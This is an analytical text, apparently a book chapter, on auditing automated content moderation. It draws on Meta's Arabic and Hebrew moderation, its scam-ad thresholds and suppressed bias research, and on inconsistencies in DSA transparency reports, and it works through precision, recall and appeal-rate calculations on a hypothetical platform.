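In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about antisemitism and incitement on its platforms. The Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to do this, and it published its findings in September 2022 (BSR (2022)).

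BSR interviewed employees and affected people, examined individual cases and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation. It found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both languages, but wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR found no evidence of deliberate bias, but it did find what it called unintentional bias, meaning that apparently neutral policies and processes affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

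Some of the causes were in the software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it detected much more Arabic content before anyone reported it. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the classifier was trained on the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it.

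Other causes lay outside the classifiers. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold. A contractor's employee also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, an error that no test of the classifiers would have caught. The employee was copying terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, but many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

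BSR could not properly compare the languages because Meta had no data on how often posts in each one broke the rules. As on the hypothetical platform, more wrongful removals per user could result from more violations or from a worse system. The missing Hebrew classifier and the problems with dialect make a worse system very likely, but nobody outside Meta can say how much of the gap they explain. BSR published no error rates because it considered the internal data too unreliable to disclose in detail. It also said that its findings should not be considered an audit.

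The report made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to carrying out ten in full and four in part. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and now required its own specialists to approve additions to the lists of blocked terms. Meta (2023) declared the work on the Hebrew classifier complete. After considering a separate Arabic classifier for each dialect, it decided to add software that recognises a post's dialect.

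The war that began in October 2023 soon tested these changes. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that the automated tools still performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic. Meta also set stricter filters for comments from the Palestinian territories than for the rest of the region, which a spokesperson said was because more comments from there broke the rules (Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*). Even if that was true, stricter filters would probably have increased the share of permitted Palestinian comments that Meta hid.

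Meta also seems to have checked its work less thoroughly in Hebrew. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a system in which experts grade moderation decisions to produce an accuracy score for each language. Arabic had such a score, but scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible", according to the documents. The former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew the language. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew speakers. *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint letter from ARTICLE 19 and 11 other organisations in October, still accused the company of removing too much content about Palestine and failing to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew adequately.

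The following month, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. It said it expected the new routing to reduce errors but gave no error rates for either language from before or after the change.

One of the recommendations Meta dropped was to track how common hate speech is against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. In 2022, Meta said this was difficult to measure and carried a risk of profiling. Three years later, it cited limited resources and other priorities.

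## Turning audit findings into company decisions

The auditors of the hypothetical platform found that the harassment system's precision is 70%, below the 75% the company committed to. Its reviewers use an outdated labelling guide, and people who write in the minority language are almost four times as likely to lose a permitted post. Suppose the auditors also confirmed their suspicion that successful appeals never reach the training data. Users will notice no difference from these findings until someone with authority over the system changes it.

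### From a finding to a repeat test

Raji and colleagues want the plan for fixing problems found in an audit to reduce each risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The audit team and leadership can review the plan, but that phrase leaves a lot of room for argument. A company can reduce the ambiguity by giving every finding a severity rating, an owner, a deadline and a test that the fix must pass before anyone closes the case.

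| Finding | Severity | Owner | Deadline | Remedy | Test before closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of 70% | High | Head of enforcement | 30 days | New threshold, perhaps with human review | New sample of 1,000 removed posts |
| More wrongful removals in the minority language | High | Head of the classifier team | 90 days | New training data labelled by fluent speakers | Error rates in each language |
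| Outdated labelling guide | Medium | Head of harassment policy | 14 days | Corrected guide and relabelled examples | Insults to politicians that the rule permits |
| Appeal decisions missing from the training data | Medium | Head of data engineering | 60 days | Automatic transfer of reversed decisions | Trace of 100 successful appeals |

The auditors had ranked the missing appeals highest, mainly because the problem was hard to notice. Now that they have found it, its priority depends only on its severity and frequency. Revising the labelling guide has the shortest deadline because new training labels based on the old guide would be wrong.

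The owner of an audit finding should be a named person. When the Colombian police cartoon stayed in Meta's hash database after an alert, no single team was responsible for all such databases. The auditors should set the severity rating themselves, because an owner who is short of engineers will be tempted to call a problem minor. But the owner usually knows more than the auditors about which remedy will work.

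Engineers may believe they have fixed a problem when they haven't, so someone else should repeat the test on posts from after the change. If 800 of 1,000 newly removed posts broke the rule, the 95% interval for precision is about 77.5% to 82.5%. That is above the 75% minimum, so the auditors can close the finding. If only 760 did, the interval is about 73% to 79%, which is inconclusive because it includes the minimum. The auditors would need around 7,000 labels to confirm that a system with 76% precision meets the minimum. They should also remeasure recall and the error rates for each language, because a change that improves precision can make those worse.

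Many companies have a process for approving new products that they could also use for changes to moderation. TSPA describes pre-launch risk assessments that draw on product, engineering, legal and policy staff and end in a plan for reducing the risks. It suggests tracking what percentage of launches were assessed and how many of the recommended safety features the company built. Every new model or threshold on a live platform is effectively a launch. A sensible rule would block the release of any change affected by an open high-severity finding unless a senior person formally accepts the risk.

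### Choosing a remedy

More training data may help a classifier that has seen too little of the minority language, but it can't fix a badly written rule. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of Reuters articles from The Pulitzer Prizes, describes an example from internal Meta documents about scam advertising. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, while the others, such as promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that enforced those rules perfectly would still have left most of these scams up, so the company needed to change the rules.

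Human review helps only if it happens in time. Meta gave special protection to ads bought through its largest Chinese agencies. When software flagged one of these, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. A company that adds human review also has to decide whether posts stay visible until they are reviewed and how many reviewers it needs.

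The company can also withdraw part of a system. It might stop removing one kind of post automatically and rely on user reports until the classifier improves. This makes sense if most of those removals are wrong and the violations are fairly mild, but it leaves the people receiving the abuse to report it.

### What a higher threshold costs

The quickest way to raise precision is usually to raise the removal threshold. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly removing a permitted post, C2 the cost of missing a violation, and p the probability that a particular post breaks the rule. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C2. Removal is the better choice when

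p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving up a violation, the system should remove any post that is more likely than not to be a violation. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the system should remove a post only when the probability of a violation exceeds 80%.

The rule requires calibrated scores. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the posts to which it gives a probability of 0.4 violate the content policy. Auditors can check this by labelling a sample of posts at each score.

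On the hypothetical platform, engineers propose a higher threshold. The auditors can calculate its effect in advance because the logs contain the scores of all 60,000 posts that the system removes each day. With the new threshold, the system would remove 45,000 posts a day, of which 36,000 broke the rule. It would leave up 9,000 more permitted posts a day but miss 6,000 more violations. The change is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful removal does more than two thirds as much harm as a missed violation.

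The company could instead use the higher threshold and send the 15,000 posts between the two thresholds to human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of violations and pass 95% of permitted posts.

| Option | Posts removed | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 60,000 | 42,000 | 18,000 | 70% | 84% |
| Higher threshold | 45,000 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 80% | 72% |
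| Higher threshold and human review | 50,850 | 41,400 | 9,450 | 81% | 83% |

Human review looks like by far the best option, but reviewing the 15,000 daily posts at a minute each would take 250 hours of work a day. The posts are also borderline, so reviewers would probably make more mistakes than usual.

If the company can't afford the reviewers, it has to weigh the harm of silencing a user against the harm of leaving a user exposed to harassment. Raji and colleagues call the choice between false positives and false negatives "a question about values" that nobody can answer without stating what those values are. No statistician can supply C1 and C2, but the company can still use the formula to work out what values a given threshold implies. Managers who reject the higher threshold, knowing these figures, are implying that a wrongful removal is at most two thirds as bad as a missed violation.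 They may well believe that, but they should have to state that judgment explicitly.

The two-thirds figure comes from considering the 15,000 posts together. Of these, 40% broke the rule, but the share is presumably higher near the new threshold than near the old one, so the best threshold may lie between the two. The harm from a mistake may also vary with the type of post. For instance, missing a threat is worse than missing a mild insult, so the system should need less certainty to remove a threat.

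### Accepting a risk

Sometimes a company will decide to accept a problem, for example by keeping the current threshold for three months while it hires reviewers. Raji and colleagues want audits to identify the people who can act on the results, but they don't specify who may accept a risk.

An executive who controls the budget and answers for harm to users could decide whether to accept most risks found in an audit, while the most serious should go to the company's management body. The product manager is a poor choice because a delay to fix the problem would hurt the manager's own targets. The auditors shouldn't decide either, since they would later have to judge their own decision. A junior employee should never have to sign for a risk they lack the authority or money to reduce.

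The record of the decision should state the harm in numbers, such as "18,000 wrongful removals a day, of which 5,400 are in the minority language". It should also give the evidence, the remedies the company rejected and what they would have cost, the reason for waiting, and the name of the person who decided. Most importantly, it should include an expiry date, because without one a temporary exception can become permanent unnoticed. The company should reopen the decision early if the problem gets worse, for example if wrongful removals in the minority language rise above 7,000 a day.

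### Meta's 95% rule for scam advertisers

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. In the threshold formula, C1 / (C1 + C2) = 0.95, where C1 is the harm from a wrongful ban and C2 is the harm from a missed scammer. If the scores are calibrated, the rule therefore treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. If only 80% of advertisers at that threshold were fraudulent, the rule would treat a wrongful ban as four times as bad.

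There are good reasons to require more certainty for banning an advertiser than for removing a post, because a small business that can't advertise may lose most of its customers. Meta also charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more in its ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". The ratio therefore compares a wrongful ban with the extra harm from penalising a scammer instead of banning one. Penalty bids may reduce that harm, but they also bring Meta more money from each scam ad that wins an auction. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said tests after their introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

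A ratio of 19 to 1 is still hard to defend if the costs include victims' losses. One internal document estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and another put the yearly revenue from such ads at about $7 billion. Small advertisers could collect at least eight strikes for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked them, and some large spenders more than 500.

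The documents suggest that revenue was a major consideration. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers reportedly could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit covered legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. The company's own cost of missing a scammer could therefore be negative, because it kept the fee while the victim bore the loss, which C2 includes only if someone deliberately adds it.

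Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach. Meta had estimated internally that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and other banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that it was company policy to act only when regulators forced it to. He did not address the 95% rule in the article. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. This is encouraging, though users may also report less if they expect nothing to happen. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of fraudsters messaging users, and they aimed to reduce this to 75%.

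A second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, reported that Meta had dropped an effective remedy. Meta had calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to one document, the company then asked the team to pause its work following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", a reference to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%.

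Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. But in February 2025, managers wrote that Meta would permanently tolerate more misconduct from Chinese advertisers than from others and would aim to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said this reflected a decision to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. The managers had accepted a risk indefinitely on behalf of people who would never hear about it.

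### Instagram's study of disabled accounts

Meta measured scam advertising in detail, but managers allegedly stopped research into racial bias on Instagram. In mid-2019, Facebook researchers studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who appeared to be white. Current and former employees told NBC News that managers ordered them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*.

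It is unclear whether the company introduced the original system. The Hill reports that it did, despite the finding. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm*, the original rules never took effect, and Instagram launched a revised version that staff were not allowed to test for racial bias.

Facebook replied that the researchers' method was flawed. Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, said the company had not ignored the research and had set additional standards so that work on bias would be "rigorous and ethical". Gizmodo noted that Facebook did not deny halting the studies.

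Facebook's objection may have had some merit. The researchers inferred race from behaviour, and the 50% figure compares how often accounts were disabled, not how often the decision was wrong. But the problem was serious enough to justify a better study. If the revised rules had removed the disparity, repeating the test would have been the easiest way to prove it. In November 2021, the company announced that it would look into whether its platforms treated users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021).

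### Facebook's "worst of the worst" project

Another group of Facebook researchers did get to present its findings to executives, who rejected most of its proposal. The Washington Post reported on the project using internal documents it had obtained, and the Press Herald republished the article.

In 2019, the researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Nearly all of the ten that users considered worst targeted minority groups. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states broadly agreed. Yet according to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt, disgust and statements of inferiority aimed at white people and men, although the period covered is unclear. The software was better at finding common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" than rarer and more harmful ones. Facebook's public claims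 obscured this problem by citing its proactive rate, which put the share of hate speech that its algorithms found before users reported it at more than 80%.

The team proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups at first: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race. It would still remove direct threats against anyone, and users could report other posts for human review. In February 2020, executives including Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, rejected the most substantial changes. A document prepared for Kaplan had warned of resistance from "conservative partners". The executives did let the software stop automatically removing attacks on white people, men and Americans. In *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) described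 the project, then in its early stages, as a major overhaul that reversed years of "race-blind" practices.

Facebook said it had put parts of the project into effect after a "rigorous internal discussion". Stone said the full proposal would have reduced automatic removals of, for example, claims that women are inferior. This objection is substantive, since women were not among the five groups. He also mentioned contempt for multiracial people, which is puzzling because the five groups included people of mixed race.

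Thresholds based on severity might have answered part of the objection. If missing one of the worst dehumanising posts does four times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the system should remove a post when the probability of a violation exceeds 20%. If missing "men are pigs" does only a quarter as much harm as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 80%. The company could apply these thresholds to attacks on any group. It would still have to decide which posts are worst, and the survey was at least a reasonable start.

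Executives are entitled to reject a recommendation, and the evidence about users' opinions didn't oblige them to protect only five groups. Facebook's treatment of the outside civil rights auditors it hired in 2018 is harder to justify. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. She later learned of the research and concluded that "clearly, they have collected some data along these lines". Stone said Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness".

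### Meta's change of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Blackwell (2025) recounts in *Content Moderation Futures* that the company ended third-party fact-checking, greatly reduced automated detection and demotion of posts, and moved safety teams from California to Texas. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, and said it would require higher confidence before its systems removed a post.

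The announcement came shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and critics saw it as a political concession. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, agreed that Meta had removed too much of some content. But it called moving the teams "more political than practical", arguing that people in Texas are no less biased than people in California. Still, if Meta's estimate was right, there was also a strong practical case for changing the system.

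Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation had barely changed. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook in the first quarter, while the company removed less content overall.

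The "mistakes" in these reports are wrongful removals, and a platform can reduce them by removing less, as Social Media Today objected. The higher threshold on the hypothetical platform would halve wrongful removals, from 18,000 to 9,000, but increase missed violations by 75%, from 8,000 to 14,000. If missed posts still got an average of 100 views and removed ones five, prevalence by views would rise from 0.10% to 0.16%. The company could still truthfully announce that it had halved its mistakes while more than 99.8% of views remained free of harassment.

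Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative than a count of mistakes. Meta first published worldwide precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was still wrong, at the better end of the January estimate. The figures don't show how much precision improved, because that estimate was vague and the largest reported reductions in mistakes covered only the United States. By mid-2026, precision on Instagram had risen to around 92%.

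Recall would show whether Meta caught a smaller share of violating content after the change, but Meta's reports don't include it. They include prevalence, which is harder to interpret. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributed this to real-world events. That may be right, since wars and attacks produce violent footage, but weaker enforcement would also raise prevalence. Internal auditors could compare recall before and after the change, using the same rule and reviewer instructions.

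### Why a company might prefer not to look

An audit can create evidence against the company that commissioned it. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertising on behalf of the state's residents. Citing the leaked documents, the county alleges that Meta earned as much as $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta replied that the claim relied on reporting that "distorts our motives". The company said it had removed over 159 million scam ads the previous year and would fight the lawsuit (Quartz, 2026).

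Once an internal number becomes public, the company can't control how others interpret it. Another lawsuit uses the 95% rule to allege that Meta does not remove ads even when it puts the odds of a scam "as high as 95%", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. Reuters had described a threshold for banning advertisers, which isn't quite the same as one for removing ads.

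The Consumer Federation of America has also sued Meta. In July 2026, it was disputing whether Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from much liability for what others post, protects Meta from the federation's claims (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

If Meta had never estimated its revenue from scams, the plaintiffs would have found it harder to make their case. A cautious executive might conclude that the company should measure less, or avoid writing down the results. Likewise, a memo showing the gap between the two languages on the hypothetical platform would help anyone suing for discrimination, who would otherwise have to reconstruct the gap from outside the company.

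This reasoning is understandable but short-sighted, because the company would also lose the information it needs to fix the problem, and the harm would continue to grow. A finding followed by a prompt remedy looks much better in court than one followed by a memo about lost revenue. Stone made this kind of defence when he said that Meta had estimated the revenue to check its planned investments in fighting fraud, and had then made those investments. Laws that require companies to assess their risks also weaken the incentive not to investigate, because failing to do an assessment is itself a breach.

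### Protecting findings from suppression

Audits are easier to suppress when nobody expects a result, so a company should approve a schedule of tests in advance, including repeat tests, and require a written reason from anyone who cancels one. If Instagram had scheduled a test for racial disparity when it revised its rules, a manager would have had to explain in writing why it shouldn't be run.

Every finding should also go into a register that records each change, such as a lowered severity rating or an extended deadline, with who made it and why. When managers dispute the method, a second team or an outside statistician can review it while the work continues.

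Outside auditors need a list of all relevant internal studies, because they can't request research they don't know exists. Murphy's team asked about the targets of hate speech but didn't learn of the project. A complete list would have made it much harder for the company to leave the project out of its answer.

These safeguards depend on independent auditors and on employees willing to speak up. Blackwell, who ran workshops with 33 people working in content moderation, writes that companies impose strict non-disclosure agreements and that frequent layoffs leave staff worried about their jobs. The participants also described business incentives that conflict with user safety. A study of 33 volunteers can't establish how common these problems are across the industry, but it helps explain why an analyst who needs the job might drop an unwelcome result without being told to.

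Most of what the public knows about the Instagram study, the hate-speech project and Meta's scam advertising came from leaks and anonymous employees. Leaks are a poor substitute for a working process because they can be selective, as Meta complained, and often come too late to help the people affected. Executives rejected the hate-speech proposal in February 2020, but the Washington Post did not report the decision until November 2021. Some of the scam documents dated from 2022, three years before Reuters published its story.

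## Reporting error rates to the public and checking the reports

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report regularly on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Very large online platforms must report twice a year and, under Article 42, break down the accuracy indicators by each official EU language.

Platforms must also explain individual decisions. When a platform removes a user's post, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, which must disclose any use of automation. Article 24 requires the platform to send the statement to a public database "without undue delay". Eight social media platforms sent about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

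The database is large, but it can't show whether a removal was right, because it records details such as the type of content and the grounds for the decision and leaves out the post itself. On the hypothetical platform, the 18,000 wrongful removals a day would look just like the 42,000 correct ones, and the 8,000 missed violations wouldn't appear at all. Anyone who wants an error rate has to rely on the platform's own report.

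### Common templates and incompatible figures

In their early DSA reports, companies chose their own measures. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) point out in *From Reports to Reality* that Instagram gave an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok gave an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. The two companies may have measured quite different things, so these figures don't show that TikTok's software was six times as good. An overturn rate presumably counts only the decisions that Instagram later reversed.

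Since July 2025, an EU regulation has required the reports to follow common templates. The reports must give the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, overall and for each of the 24 official EU languages. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures, which are in the first three columns of numbers below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
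|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

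The last column follows from the other three if a company calculated them all from the same set of decisions. On the hypothetical platform, for every 100 harassing posts, the software misses 16 and wrongly removes 36 permitted ones, which makes 52 mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.74%, so mistakes make up 0.26% of posts. Harassing posts must therefore make up 0.26% × 100 / 52, or 0.5%, which is the correct prevalence. In general:

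share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The companies appear to have measured very different sets of posts. The figures for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content are consistent with measuring ordinary content, where violations are rare. TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the posts it measured broke the rules, but it removes only about 0.5% of uploads, so it probably measured posts that its software or users had already flagged. TikTok's recall of 93.8% also equals the share of violating content that it says its software acted on without human review. If "violating content" means violations that TikTok found, the recall figure leaves out the violations it missed.

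Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore look worse than TikTok's only because Facebook set itself a harder test. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is too low to be a plausible measure of how much abuse the company's software finds. Its accuracy of 98.9% doesn't show that the software works well, because violations were so rare.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would mean an accuracy of at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from several countries or systems. If other companies did the same, their implied shares are unreliable too.

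A company can also publish different error rates for the same period. In its DSA reports, Meta gave a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. In its worldwide enforcement report for the third quarter of 2025, which falls in the same period, it gave more than 90% and more than 87%. The share of mistaken removals on Instagram was therefore 3% according to the DSA figure and nearly 13% according to the worldwide one. Both could be true, because the DSA figure covers automated systems in the EU and the other covers Meta's enforcement worldwide. A journalist who quoted either figure without stating what it covers would mislead readers.

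The breakdown by language is even patchier. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it reported on 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

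Reporting error rates by country is a poor substitute for reporting them by language. If the hypothetical platform's two languages share a country, the national false positive rate would be 0.18%, and the report would not show that the rate for speakers of the minority language is 0.54%.

### Testing Instagram's reports for consistency

Any error rate needs a reliable count of decisions as its denominator. To check Instagram's counts, Sekwenz and colleagues added up the parts of each total in its first four DSA reports, compared the reports with other sources such as the database, and looked for unexplained changes from one report to the next.

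The first report's total was 76.3 million removals, but its named categories add up to only 4.9 million. The total included unspecified "other violations", so the problem is more a missing explanation than an arithmetic error. Spam may account for much of the difference, because the second report introduced a spam category with 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, total removals had fallen to 6.8 million, and Instagram didn't explain the decline.

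Sekwenz and colleagues also compared the number of accounts that Instagram reported terminating with the number in the database.

| Report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 million | 0.1 million | 99% fewer |
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% fewer |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% fewer |
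| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% more |

The gap for the first report probably means little, since the database opened only in late September 2023. The other gaps are harder to dismiss. Late entries could explain part of them, since over the last three reports combined, the database has 45.3 million terminations and the reports have 51.8 million, a difference of 13%. Different definitions may explain more, because Instagram's reports refer to "account terminations" and its database entries refer to "account restrictions", which could include milder penalties.

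### Comparing eight platforms

The common templates let Trujillo and colleagues run similar checks on eight platforms at once. They downloaded all 630 million statements and counted the actions each company had taken on its own initiative under its own rules. Each count should match the one in the company's report.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
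| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| YouTube, ads | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's ads business reported action counts within about 10% of what they had entered in the database. Snapchat reported 29 times as many actions as it had entered, and YouTube reported roughly 180 times as many for user content. For those two, an outsider who divided the number of reversed decisions by the database count would get a much higher error rate than one who used the report's count.

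The database can also show more actions than a company's report. It has 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed notices of illegal content, while Snapchat's report has 2,961. Even when totals match, the data may be unreliable. YouTube's two counts for ads almost agree, but its report attributes far more of those actions to automation than the database does. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports, yet they marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated.

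X had the poorest database records. It sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its statements then arrived a median of 31 days after the decision. Nearly all of them described the content as synthetic media, which is implausible for a network of mostly written posts. Yet Trujillo and colleagues gave X's report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, level with Facebook's and Instagram's, and gave X's database entries only 1. They suspect that separate teams produce the report and the entries. The scores involve some judgment, but the difference is large.

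Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define terms such as "automated" more precisely and to have software check every report before publication. The software could reject wrong language codes and, with a few more lines of code, flag combinations like Snapchat's 84%, 94% and 95%, but it couldn't verify that a plausible figure was true.

That requires comparing the published records with the platform's own. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two steps. An investigator would first compare the report with the database, then use the platform's posts and moderation data to work out what statements the company should have filed and look for missing or inaccurate ones. Regulators and approved researchers could request the data under Article 40 of the DSA, although researchers have found access slow and difficult. Internal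 auditors could start the same day. On the hypothetical platform, they would check whether 60,000 logged removals produced 60,000 statements, then read a random sample of both.

On 2 December 2026, the Commission brought the largest platforms and search engines together with national regulators to discuss these problems. The data in both the reports and the database "must be complete, accurate and comparable", according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Participants discussed the report format, the labels for different violations, data quality and inconsistencies in how companies use the two systems, and promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible. There is no company name or deadline in the Commission's account, so it is difficult to say what will change.

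### EY's assessment of Meta's figures

Meta paid for a check of its enforcement figures before the DSA's audits began. In 2022, it published an assessment by the accounting firm EY of its Community Standards Enforcement Report for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to the specified criteria and stated them fairly in all material respects. This was stronger evidence than a comparison of two public sources, because an accountant with access to the company's records can trace a figure back to them.

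But EY assessed the figures that Meta had chosen to publish, such as prevalence and the proactive rate. These included neither precision nor recall, so users could not learn from EY's conclusion how many removals were wrong or how much abuse the company missed. The conclusion also didn't cover whether Meta's rules were good.

### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions by online platforms, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%, according to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Users who broke no rule have more reason to appeal, so the share of contested decisions that were reversed can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions.

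Suppose that on the hypothetical platform, users appeal 10% of the 18,000 wrongful removals and 2% of the 42,000 correct ones.

| Removals | Number per day | Share appealed | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Correct | 42,000 | 2% | 840 | 0 |
| Total | 60,000 | 4.4% | 2,640 | 1,800 |

Perfect reviewers would restore 1,800 of the 2,640 posts, so 68% of appeals would succeed, although only 30% of removals were wrong. Under the same moderation system, the success rate would be 30% if users appealed wrongful and correct removals at the same rate. It would be 8% if the appeal rates were reversed because spammers and trolls appealed everything while ordinary users gave up.

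The relationship is simple to write in terms of odds:

odds of a successful appeal = odds that a removal was wrong × (share of wrongful removals appealed / share of correct removals appealed)

An outsider can't use this to calculate the error rate from the success rate because the last term is unknown. If people were five times as likely to appeal a wrongful decision as a correct one, the EU's 30% success rate would correspond to an error rate of about 8%. This generously assumes that the platforms' reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

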